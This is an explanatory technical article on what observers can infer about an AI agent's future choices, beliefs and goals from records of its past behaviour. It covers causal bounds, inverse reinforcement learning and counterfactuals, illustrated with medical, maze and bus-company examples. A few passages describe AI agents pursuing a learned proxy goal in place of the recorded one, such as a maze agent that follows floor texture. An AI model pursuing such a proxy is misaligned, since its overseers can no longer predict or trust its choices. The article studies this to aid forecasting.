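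### Several settings, vague changes and new populations

Theorem 2 concerns an agent that is grounded in several settings, in which different parts of the planned change have already taken place. Suppose a new ward will fix both blood pressure and blood sugar at 1. In the ordinary record, each is 1 for 70% of patients, independently of the other, so both are 1 for only 49%, and the observer can't exclude anything. But suppose there is also a trial in which a drug fixed everyone's blood sugar at 1. In that trial, 30% of patients still have a different blood pressure from the one planned for the ward. If treatment 1 succeeds with a blood pressure of 1 in 60% of all trial cases and treatment 0 in 10%, the bound is

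0.6 − (0.1 + 0.3) = +0.2

The observer can now exclude treatment 0. If blood sugar is also unrelated to how patients respond, the ordinary record alone would give 0.42 − (0.07 + 0.51) = −0.16. In general, the theorem lets the observer take the figures for the two decisions from different settings and keep the best resulting bound, so an extra setting never makes the bound worse.

If an agent knows which variables' mechanisms will change but not how, the observer can't exclude any decision, however large the record (Theorem 3). Suppose the agent expects every patient's blood pressure to switch, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The record shows each patient's response only at the blood pressure that patient had. The agent could therefore believe that after the switch treatment 1 will fail for everyone and treatment 0 will succeed for everyone, or the reverse, and still be grounded. As a result,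 the preference gap can have any value from −1 to 1, even in the hospital where the bound was +0.5.

Some of this information returns if both the observer and the agent know what the new population looks like. Theorem 4 covers shifts in variables that the agent observes. In the simple case where it observes only Z, the bound is

Δ(d, d′) ≥ 1 − (2 − P(Y = 1, z | do(d)) − P(Y = 0, z | do(d′))) / P_σ(z)

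where P_σ(z) is the share of the new population with Z = z. (The general formula in the main text of the paper has a sign error. This version follows the proof.)

In the paper's example, the medical AI moves to an older population in which 90% have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% before. In the old record, treatment 1 never failed at a blood pressure of 1, but nobody knows how the other 60% of patients would respond at that level. Among the 90 in every 100 new patients with this blood pressure, treatment 1 could therefore fail for at most 60 and must work for at least 30. Treatment 0 could work for at most 80, the 20 known successes plus the 60 unknown cases. The gap is therefore at least 30/90 − 80/90, or about −0.56.

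In the other direction, the formula gives −1, which provides no information. Bellot and colleagues point out that the bound in Theorem 4 is not always as tight as it could be. Here, the formula allows treatment 1 to succeed for 100 patients when there are only 90, and capping the number of successes at 90 raises the bound to −0.89. In the hospital, the bound for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 1 − 0.5/P_σ(z). The observer can therefore still exclude treatment 0 for patients with a blood pressure of 1 if more than half of the new population has that blood pressure.

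The calculation also assumes that the populations differ only in how blood pressure arises, not in the mechanism that determines whether a treatment works.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Few real agents have perfect beliefs or always pick the best option. Bellot and colleagues therefore work out how the bounds change when each assumption holds only approximately. The table shows some of their results for do(Z = 1), with the same formulas applied to the hospital.

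| Assumption | Medical example: 1 over 0 | Medical example: 0 over 1 | Hospital: 1 over 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is exactly grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| Its beliefs are off by up to 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| It pursues a proxy that matches at least 90% of successes | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.28 |

**Approximate grounding.** In the second row, the agent's beliefs about each treatment can differ from the truth by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so its probability for any event is wrong by at most 0.1. The bound depends on two probabilities, one for each treatment, so errors in both can lower it by up to 0.2. The paper estimated the minimum gaps for the medical example by drawing possible beliefs at random, and got −0.55 and −0.88. The exact minimums are slightly lower because random draws seldom hit the extremes. The hospital forecast still holds with errors of this size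 and fails only if they reach 0.25.

**Imperfect maximisation.** Suppose the agent reliably chooses the better option only when the difference in expected utility exceeds a threshold λ. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the bound exceeds λ. The hospital's AI will still avoid treatment 0 if λ is below 0.5, or below 0.3 if its beliefs may also be off by 0.1.

The AI may have learned to pursue a proxy goal, its own notion of health Y\*, instead of the recorded measure Y. The paper's example assumes that when Y indicates success, Y\* does too with probability at least α, for every treatment and blood pressure in the record. The bound for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then α · P(Y = 1, z | do(treatment 1)) − 1. With α = 0.9, the bound in the medical example is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64.

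This bound can never be above zero, so an observer who knows only α can't rule anything out, even in the hospital. The assumption doesn't limit how the agent sees recorded failures, so the agent might count every failure of treatment 0 as a success. Suppose the observer also knows that the agent counts at most 10% of failures as successes. In the hospital, 70% of cases under treatment 0 are failures with a blood pressure of 1. The agent could then credit treatment 0 with at most 0.2 + 0.07 = 0.27 in the known cases, and the bound rises to 0.72 − (0.27 + 0.1) = +0.35. The observer needs to know how the proxy relates to the recorded goal only in the old setting, because the bounds already allow for any relationship among the unknown cases.

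**Partial causal knowledge.** The bounds become tighter if the observer can rule out some hidden causes. Suppose exercise accounts for everything that links blood pressure and success in the medical example, apart from the effect of blood pressure itself. Among recorded patients with a blood pressure of 1, half exercise. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, while treatment 0 works for 70% of those who exercise and 30% of those who don't. Under do(Z = 1), these success rates stay the same and only the share of people who exercise is unknown. It is at most 80%, because 20% of all patients already had a blood pressure of 1 and didn't exercise. Treatment 0 can then succeed for at most

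0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

of patients, and treatment 1 succeeds for all of them. The bound rises from −0.4 to +0.38, and the observer can exclude treatment 0. However, the agent has to believe the causal assumption too. If exercise really does account for the link but the agent's world model includes some other hidden cause, the tighter bound doesn't apply. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the agent about such facts so that it can update its world model.

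**Limited data.** All of these results assume that the probabilities in the record are known exactly. Bellot and Dhir study small samples in a related problem, bounding causal effects. They trained a neural network on simulated data sets to output a distribution over an effect's possible values. In tests on systems of two yes-or-no variables, the ranges almost always contained the true bounds. The ranges' average width fell only from 0.70 with 10 observations to 0.63 with 400. Most of the remaining width comes from missing causal information.

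### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour can reveal an agent's beliefs about the fairness and harm of its own decisions. Under their main definition, an agent regards a decision as fair to someone if it believes the outcome would have been just as good had that person belonged to another group, such as a different race or gender. They prove (Theorem 5) that any behaviour is compatible with the agent believing its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense, and that no behaviour can show it believes they are even close to fair. (Behaviour does place some limits on another measure, which compares people when an experimenter has set only their group differently.) Harm is easier to bound. A person is harmed if the chosen treatment fails and a baseline treatment would have worked. If the baseline succeeds with probability p₀ and the chosen treatment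 with probability p₁, a grounded agent must believe that the share of people harmed is between max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁). (Theorem 6 as printed instead bounds the share for whom both treatments would work.) When the medical AI chooses treatment 1 over treatment 0 in the original setting, it could believe that it harms between 0% and 40% of its patients. The figure is 20% in both M₁ and M₂.

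### Can an observer see the agent's utility?

The bounds require a record of how well each decision served the agent's goal. Developers usually have one for a system they trained by reward, and an accountant could supply one for a firm that cares only about profit. Such a record is much harder to get for people. A bus company, for example, knows who boarded but has no record of how much each passenger minded the trip.

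Mistaking the agent's goal can reverse a forecast. In the hospital example, an agent that wanted treatments to fail would choose treatment 0, and the record of what each treatment does would look the same. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses a delivery drone to show why goals and beliefs both matter. The same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, and even a drone with a harmless goal is dangerous if its map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address.

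An agent's choices alone may not separate its beliefs from its goals. The online essay *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* describes a player, Alice, in the last round of a poker game. She might make the same bet because she thinks she has the better hand and wants to win money, or because she thinks she has the worse hand and wants to lose it. Bellot and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the utility is known, but it remains for any agent whose goal we have to guess.

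Even when a trained system's reward was recorded, the system may pursue something else. The maze agent that followed the floor was rewarded only for finding the pill. Its choices are consistent with seeking the pill and using the floor as a sign of where the pill was, but also with simply turning left on sand and right on grass.

### Are agents grounded?

Bellot and colleagues sum up their assumptions about the agent as "competence". They consider grounding reasonable for a system trained by reward in the relevant setting, because such a system has tried its options and seen the results. But grounding covers every decision, including those the agent rarely makes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that is unsure which causal model is true, acts, partly observes the effects, and updates its beliefs. Such an agent has little chance to correct a false belief about an action it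 has stopped taking. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) makes a similar point about planning systems, where a world model can be exact for the actions the system took and still leave doubt about those it never tried.

The observer's record must also include every possible decision, so the theorems don't apply to an agent that always makes the same choice in the same context. Bellot and colleagues suggest that an agent might explore for a while before settling, which would supply the missing cases. If the hospital's AI had only given treatment 1, an observer could no longer exclude treatment 0, because it might work just as well.

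An observer can sometimes show that an agent is not a grounded maximiser. If the agent keeps choosing the treatment that is worse, according to the record, for the patients in front of it, at least one of the assumptions is false. Passing this check is weak evidence that an agent is a grounded maximiser, because an agent that believes treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 50% will choose the same as one that knows the true rates are 100% and 50%. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves a related result for agents that pursue many different goals. If an agent is not competent at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour looks competent. Checking whether an agent is grounded therefore requires evidence other than its choices, such as tests of its predictions.

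### What the bounds leave out

The bounds depend little on the agent's own choices. They come mainly from the outcomes of each decision, which doctors could have measured in a randomised trial without any AI. If we assume that agents are grounded and know that they share a utility, the theorems give the same forecast for all of them, so they can't distinguish an agent with M₁ from one with M₂, although the two would behave differently under the new drug.

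The bounds also don't show how probable each world model is. A lower bound of −0.4 means that treatment 0 is better by 0.4 in some grounded world model, which may be far-fetched. An agent that has seen treatment 1 work for every patient with a blood pressure of 1 may well expect it to work for the next one. Real systems could therefore be more predictable than the theorems imply. To predict their behaviour more precisely, an observer would need evidence about which world models such systems tend to learn, or would have to assume a probability for each model.

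Some agents don't fit the framework. Bellot and colleagues mention systems trained never to take certain harmful actions, whatever the expected utility. An observer who knew about such a rule could exclude those actions even where the bounds exclude nothing. Bellot and colleagues also warn that the causal models used contain no loops, so the bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters, as when a thermostat and the room it heats continuously affect each other.

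Other kinds of evidence might narrow the forecast. An observer could ask a language model what it would do if its surroundings changed, although Bellot and colleagues note that its answer might not match its later behaviour. Researchers can also look inside a system. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares forecasts based on agents' plans or neuron activations with forecasts from simulation, for agents that plan explicitly, implicitly or not at all. Evidence of this kind could in principle distinguish M₁ from M₂ before anyone takes the new drug, because the two models make different predictions for patients whose blood pressure has changed.

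## How much of an agent's beliefs and goals can be recovered from its choices?

The bounds on a grounded agent's choices don't depend on knowing which world model the agent holds. An observer who wants a sharper forecast can try to infer the agent's beliefs and goals from its choices. Suppose a mouse in a T-shaped maze always turns left and always finds food there. It may want food and know where the food is, it may just like turning left, or it may want water and wrongly believe there is some on the left. All three explanations fit the mouse's past behavior, but they lead to different forecasts once the mouse learns something new.

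| What the mouse learns | Wants food | Likes turning left | Wants water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | left | left | left |
| The food is now on the right | right | left | left |
| There is water on the right and none on the left | left | left | right |

Choices depend on goals and beliefs together, so most methods assume one to recover the other. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) compares three related problems. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and an environment. The paper's own method infers the environment from a policy and a goal.

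### Finding beliefs from switching points

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) assumes that an observer knows the agent's utility and can see how the agent responds to many shifts in conditions that it has been told about. A single choice shows only which option the agent considers better. If the conditions change gradually, the point at which the agent switches to another option shows how much better it considered the first.

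Their example is a doctor who decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither. Nobody can observe the diseases directly. Suppose the observer knows how much each kind of patient gains from the painkiller, after subtracting its cost (the numbers are invented):

| Patient has | Net benefit of painkiller |
|---|---|
| Neither disease | −4 |
| Y only | 2 |
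| X only | 4 |
| Both | 9 |

The doctor has to make one decision for a whole ward. The observer can find out how the doctor thinks X affects Y.

1. **Remove X.** Tell the doctor that a treatment has cured everyone in the ward of X. If a share p of these patients has Y, the average benefit is 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4. The doctor withholds the painkiller, so the observer learns only that p is below 2/3.
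2. **Mix in patients with a known benefit.** Tell the doctor that a share q of the patients come from the cured ward and that the rest have X only. The doctor gives the painkiller when q is small and withholds it when q is large.
3. **Find the switch.** Suppose it comes at q = 0.8. The two options must be equally good there, so 0.8(6p − 4) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, which gives p = 0.5.
4. **Repeat with X present.** Describe a ward where everyone has caught X, and mix in patients with neither disease. If the doctor now switches at q = 1/3, the same calculation shows that the doctor expects 80% of people with X to have Y.

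The doctor therefore acts as if disease X raises the share of people with disease Y from 50% to 80%. If similar tests show that Y has no effect on X, the observer can infer from one yes-or-no decision that the arrow in the causal graph runs from X to Y, although both diseases are hidden.

Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the setting. If its regret is zero under every shift in a large family, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. The family includes fixing a variable, moving or flipping its values, hiding information from the agent, and random mixtures of these changes. The exceptions, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average, have measure zero, like those in the causal hierarchy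 theorem. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that affect its utility. The painkiller meets this condition because it doesn't cure either disease. Most control tasks don't meet it, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

If regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate. Suppose the doctor may choose either option when they differ by less than 0.1. The switch could then come anywhere between q = 0.78 and q = 0.82, and the estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.52. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 roughly doubles the possible error. The theorem shows that, in general, the error grows roughly in proportion to regret when regret is small. Very weak causal effects can't be distinguished from this error, so the recovered graph may lack some arrows, but it contains no false ones.

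Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated the agents instead of training them. Each agent made the best decision, which the researchers had calculated, but chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within its allowed regret. When the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method found the right direction of cause about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

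The method's main drawback for a forecaster is that it needs a large set of the agent's responses to new conditions, which are what the forecaster wants to predict. It is most practical for an agent that can answer many hypothetical questions or be run many times in simulation. Even then, the proof assumes unlimited, exact answers. Levine says it is an open problem how many experiments are enough if each one yields a single sampled action.

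Recovering an agent's causal model helps an observer predict its choices under other shifts. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their theorem, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under any shift in the modelled variables and for any goal that depends on them. An observer who already knows the true causal model may not need to question the agent at all. If the agent reliably keeps its regret low across such shifts, it must act as if it held that model, so the observer can use the model to predict what the agent will do.

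### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent always knows what state it is in and follows instructions made up of several sub-goals in sequence. An observer can turn such instructions into bets. Take the mouse on the ice, which reaches the side it heads for with probability 0.75, and imagine that it could follow instructions. The observer offers it two ways to succeed:

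- start by heading left, and then reach the right-hand square at most k times in 20 attempts;
- start by heading right, and then reach the right-hand square more than k times in 20 attempts.

The mouse's first move shows which bet it has taken. At k = 14, the chance of reaching the square at most k times is 0.38, so a capable mouse first heads right. At k = 15, the chance is 0.59, so it first heads left. An observer who sees this switch can conclude that the probability of reaching the chosen side is between about 0.72 and 0.77. With only four attempts, the observer could conclude only that it is between 0.61 and 0.84.

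If P is the true probability of some transition from one state to another, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.75 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.06 if the agent is perfect. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to just 0.09. Long sequences can therefore make up for mediocre performance. However, the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes put no limits on these probabilities, as Richens and colleagues also prove.

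In the experiment, the agents learned from random movements in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The average error of the recovered probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the sequences the agents had learned to handle.

The 2025 theorem covers agents that never randomise and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For an agent that randomises, the observer looks at which bet it takes more than half the time. This works only if δ is below 1/2, because an agent that knows nothing about the ice can always get at least half the best possible chance of success by tossing a coin between the two bets.

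Seeing an agent achieve many goals in one environment is weaker evidence of how it will respond to shifts than seeing it succeed under many shifts. Suppose a button switches on a light and a bell at the same moment. An agent that knows this can pursue any goal involving the light or the bell without knowing whether the light's circuit triggers the bell. But if someone disconnects the light, the agent needs to know that to predict whether the bell will still ring. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

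Few agents are equally good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* proves that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on its current state and goal, its failure rate will be arbitrarily close to 100% on some sufficiently long goals. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. In a simulated maze of 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when the task involved a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The test requires a good estimate of the true transition probabilities, so it is useful for auditing an agent but not for learning about the world.

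### False models that fit the behaviour

All of these methods recover the true environment because they assume that the agent does well in it. Behaviour that merely looks rational isn't enough to recover it. Suppose the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but the mouse keeps heading left and finds it only 30% of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse is rational can explain this by supposing that it believes the cheese is mostly on the left. This explanation may describe the mouse well, but the belief it attributes to the mouse is false.

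*World Models in Pieces* proves that such false models exist for agents with many goals, and gives a lower bound on their error. Suppose a perfect agent would always achieve certain ten-step goals, but the agent in question achieves them less than half the time. Then the false model that makes this agent look perfect gets at least one transition probability wrong by more than 0.025, and possibly by much more.

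Learning doesn't always correct such a model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that an agent that keeps revising its model can settle on one that fits the data its own policy generates. If the agent can't represent the true model, the resulting policy may still be far from optimal.

To predict an agent, an observer may need the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is false. Richens and colleagues show that their method also works if the agent does well according to its own world model instead of the real world. The method then recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. A mouse that wrongly thinks the ice is safe would switch between the bets at a higher k, and the observer could use this mistaken belief to predict its later moves. The method no longer assumes that the agent is competent, only that it acts on the same beliefs in every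 bet.

### Subjective causal models

Economists and philosophers have long studied when an agent's preferences reveal its beliefs. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) extend this work to structural causal models. They prove that if an agent's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, there is a structural causal model, a probability distribution over its background factors and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility. The interventions can be conditional, such as "borrow a million dollars if the interest rate is 5%". One axiom implies, for example, that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

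Indifference reveals the causal beliefs. Suppose a central banker, in a fully described economic situation, compares two interventions:

- set the interest rate to 5%;
- set the interest rate to 5% and also set unemployment to 6%.

Suppose a banker is indifferent between setting the interest rate to 5% and setting it to 5% while also fixing unemployment at 6%. If the banker cares about unemployment, they must expect a 5% interest rate to bring it to 6% anyway. A banker who didn't care about unemployment would also be indifferent, so a variable's place in the agent's causal model can be recovered from choices only if the variable matters to the agent. Halpern and Piermont characterise when an agent's preferences fit only one causal model.

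Nobody can simply set unemployment to 6%, so most of these preferences would have to come from answers to hypothetical questions. Ordinary choices provide much less information, because they show an agent's favourite option but not how it ranks the others. Richens and colleagues add that most current AI systems don't satisfy the rationality axioms behind such theorems, and that the theorems may assign beliefs and goals even to an agent that acts completely at random. In that case, the beliefs summarise the agent's behaviour but aren't evidence that it has learned anything.

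### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding a reward function that would make an agent's observed policy optimal. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The observer has to know the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads to each new state. In one of the first papers on the method, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised that many rewards fit the same policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy. They chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this doesn't show that the chosen reward is the right one.

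Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse what several kinds of data reveal about a reward, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between sequences of actions. They find that multiple rewards often fit equally well even with infinite data from the same setting, and that the harm this does depends on how someone later uses the reward.

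The mouse in the T-shaped maze shows the difference. Its true reward is 10 for eating the food on the left. The table compares this reward with others that fit the record, assuming the mouse knows about each change.

| Reward | Original maze | Food moves to the right | Half as much food on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for the food | left | right | left |
| 20 for the food | left | right | left |
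| 10 for turning left | left | left | left |
| 10 for the food, 8 for water on the right | left | right | right |

Doubling every reward never changes the forecast. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change it either, provided that the agent can't change the number of steps. The other two alternatives change the forecast only when certain features of the situation change.

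The reward for turning left is a case of what researchers call potential shaping. Choose any number h(s) for each state s, and let β be the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. Then the reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β · E[h(s′) | s, a] − h(s)

ranks all policies in the same way as R, where s′ is the state that follows. The agent gets an advance when it heads for a state and pays it back on arrival. If h is 10 at the food and β is 1, the mouse earns 10 for turning left and 10 − 10 = 0 for eating. The advance depends on where each action leads. If someone moves the food to the right while R′ stays the same, turning left still earns the advance, but the mouse no longer reaches the place where it would pay it back.

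Watching the mouse in a second maze with the food on the right would reveal which reward it has. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved a general version of this in 2016. According to the summary in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), an observer who sees optimal behaviour in a class of environments with all possible dynamics can resolve every ambiguity about the reward except its scale and any added constant, which are harmless. An observer can also measure preferences by varying the odds, much as the doctor's switching points revealed beliefs. Suppose the mouse knows that the right arm always has water and that the left arm has food with probability r. If it switches from right to left when r reaches 0.8, water is worth 0.8 times as much to it as food.

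### Forecasts that don't need the utility

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice have found that observed choices can determine some forecasts even when they don't determine the agent's utilities. Their models describe people or firms that repeatedly choose between a few options while considering the future, such as a bus company that decides each month whether to replace an old engine.

Each option's payoff includes a random part that the company sees but the analyst doesn't. If the analyst assumes a distribution for the random part, the frequency of replacement reveals the average advantage of replacing an engine over keeping it. In the common logit model,

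P(replace) = 1 / (1 + e^(−advantage))

The advantage of replacing an engine is what the company saves later minus what it pays now, and the record doesn't show how large either amount is. The table gives two explanations for a company that replaces old engines 73% of the time. For simplicity, all the savings come in the following month and the company doesn't discount them.

| | High cost, high savings | Low cost, low savings |
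|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing the engine | 5 | 1 |
| Later savings from a new engine | 6 | 2 |
| Advantage of replacing | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of replacing now | 73% | 73% |
| Chance with a subsidy of 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Chance if half of new engines are no better than old ones | 12% | 50% |

The analyst can forecast the response to the subsidy without knowing the cost or the savings, because the subsidy raises the advantage from 1 to 2 in both cases. Unreliable engines would halve the savings, so the response to them depends on how large the savings are.

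Potential shaping explains the general pattern. The two explanations differ by an amount of the form h(s) − β · E[h(s′) | s, a], which doesn't affect choices under the old dynamics. Adding a known payment to an option doesn't change that difference, so every utility that fits the observed choices gives the same forecast. New dynamics change the expected value of h(s′), and the utilities then give the same forecast only if that value changes by the same amount for every option.

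As with the bounds on a grounded agent's choices, the analyst can use this approach to answer a question about behaviour without reconstructing the whole agent. The analyst still needs the right distribution for the random part, the right discount rate and a subsidy measured in the same units as the payoffs. Evidence beyond the company's choices can also help. In this example, an invoice for an engine would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

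### Reward or irrationality?

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent is optimal, or nearly so. But people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a reward into a policy a planner, which includes a person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy regardless of the reward.

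A mouse that turns left therefore has some strange explanations:

- it wants nothing and turns left regardless;
- it wants to do exactly what it does, and always takes the largest immediate reward;
- it wants to avoid everything it does, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Watching the mouse in more mazes doesn't rule out these explanations, because each is consistent with whatever the mouse does there. This problem is therefore harder than the ambiguity Amin and Singh resolved, which concerned agents known to be optimal.

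Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a policy doesn't help pick out the sensible one, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The strange explanations add only a few instructions to that description. A sensible explanation also has to identify which actions are mistakes, and they argue that this makes it longer. Every sensible explanation also has an equally simple counterpart, with the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given.

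Program length depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but argue that steps such as "reverse the reward" are short in any reasonable language. Choosing a language because it favours sensible explanations would also add an assumption about people that didn't come from their behaviour.

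Some researchers make assumptions about how people choose, based on what psychologists know about people. A common assumption is noisy rationality, which holds that people choose better options more often but not always. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it explains human behaviour in various data sets better than perfect rationality does. However, it treats mistakes as random, so researchers who use it will mistake a repeated error for a preference. Other methods estimate specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with the person's preferences. These methods can work well if the person has one of the biases they cover.

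A more ambitious reply is that many apparent mistakes are sensible ways to save mental effort, so we could use a theory of limited computation to work out which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. They find it more promising that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share assumptions researchers could state explicitly and build into a method.

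The theorem is a smaller problem for forecasting people's behavior than for helping them. A person who wants something and plans well behaves, in every environment, exactly like one who wants the opposite and always chooses the actions that serve that goal worst. A forecaster can use either description, but an assistant that picked the wrong one would do great harm. The choice of description does matter to a forecaster when a change affects only what a person wants or only how they plan. Suppose a commuter never buys a cheaper monthly bus pass, either because they dislike the commitment or because they keep putting off the paperwork. If the bus company replaces the form with a single click, only the commuter who was putting off the paperwork is likely to buy the pass.

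A similar ambiguity arises between an agent's decision rule and its world model. Suppose a planning system earns 6 where the best policy would earn 10. *Dual-Frontier* proves that the shortfall of 4 could come entirely from the decision rule, entirely from errors in the world model, or from any mixture of the two. An observer cannot tell which from a record of the system's ordinary behaviour, however long. Any estimate of the decision rule's share will be off by at least 2 on average in some of the worlds that fit the record. This is true even if the observer knows both the rule and the world model, because the record doesn't show how untried actions would have turned out. An experimenter can learn some of this by making the system try those actions.

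## Can a model say what a particular agent would have done on a past occasion?

Experiments can show how often an agent would choose each option under new conditions. A court or an accident investigator often needs to know something narrower, which is what one agent would have done on one past occasion. In the bus town, we could answer this for the commuter who refused on Monday because we knew the boarding rule. If nobody knows the rule, even unlimited experiments can fail to narrow down the answer at all.

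### Two rules that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose an agent sees a red or a green light and then picks action 1 or action 0. It picks 1 half the time under either light. A hidden coin, with a fresh toss on each occasion, settles the choice according to one of two rules:

| Coin | Red light, both rules | Green light, "alike" rule | Green light, "opposite" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 0 |
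| Tails | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On one occasion the light was red and the agent picked 1, so the coin must have landed heads. If the light had been green, an agent with the "alike" rule would still have picked 1, and an agent with the "opposite" rule would have picked 0.

However many times an experimenter sets the light, the results can't distinguish the two rules. Under both rules, each result is 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the light and the earlier results, so any sequence of results has the same probability under both. The rules differ only in how the response under one light relates to the response under the other on the same toss, and each toss can be observed under only one light.

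Other pairings are possible. Let r be the probability that the coin, or whatever else drives the choice, would make the agent pick 1 under both lights. The data allow any r from 0 to 1/2. If an agent picked 1 under red, the chance that it would also have picked 1 under green is r divided by 1/2, which can be anything from 0 to 1. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes the missing information as a copula, which is the dependence between random quantities whose separate distributions we know.

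Repeated trials help if part of the background factor persists between trials. For example, if a lasting trait replaced the coin, the experimenter could show the same agent both lights and see both responses.

Accurate forecasts of averages don't help us choose between the two rules, because both imply that, over many occasions, the agent would have picked 1 under green half the time. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) prove more generally that averaging the individual counterfactuals over all the episodes that might have occurred gives the ordinary interventional forecast. A model can therefore forecast every average correctly and still be wrong about each individual episode.

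### Monotone responses

One way to get an answer is to assume monotonicity, which means that a change pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Suppose the bus company has tried a fare of 1 and found that three quarters of the town rides, compared with half at a fare of 2. If a lower fare never deters anyone, everyone who rides at 2 also rides at 1. The extra quarter must then come from the half who refuse at 2, so someone who refused at 2 would have ridden at 1 with probability 1/2. This matches the earlier answer from the boarding rule, but the calculation doesn't need that rule.

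Without monotonicity, the probability could be as high as 1. That would happen if the cheap fare attracted everyone who refuses at 2 and put off half of the people who ride at 2, perhaps because they took it as a sign of bad service.

Oberst and Sontag call monotonicity plausible but untestable. If the company assumes that lower fares can only attract people, a fall in ridership at the lower fare would disprove the assumption. But a rise wouldn't confirm it, since some riders may have left while more arrived.

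### Additive noise

When a choice is an amount, analysts often assume additive noise, meaning that the background factor adds the same amount whatever the conditions. Suppose commuters take an average of 20 trips a month at a fare of 3, and 26 at a fare of 2. A commuter who took 24 trips at the higher fare was 4 above average. If the noise is additive, they would also have been 4 above average at the lower fare, taking 30 trips.

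The company can partly check this assumption, because it implies that trips are equally spread out around the average at both fares. But if the spread is also symmetric, the data would look the same even if the people who are 4 trips above average at one fare were 4 below average at the other. The answer would then be 22.

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, prove that for a whole system with additive noise, the distribution of the data and the causal graph together determine what would have happened to each individual. The result assumes that the analyst observes every variable, that the noise terms are independent, and that the graph has no loops, along with some technical conditions. However, several graphs may fit the same data.

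### Averaging over causal graphs

In one of their examples, a treatment, an outcome and a third variable all have the same average and spread, and each pair has a correlation of 1/2. Six causal graphs fit these data perfectly, one for each order in which the variables could affect one another. Take someone whose treatment and outcome were both 1, and ask what the outcome would have been with a treatment of −1. If all six graphs are equally likely, the answers are:

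| Causal order | Probability | Outcome with treatment −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome comes before the treatment | 1/2 | 1 |
| The treatment comes first | 1/3 | 0 |
| The third variable comes first, then the treatment, then the outcome | 1/6 | 1/3 |

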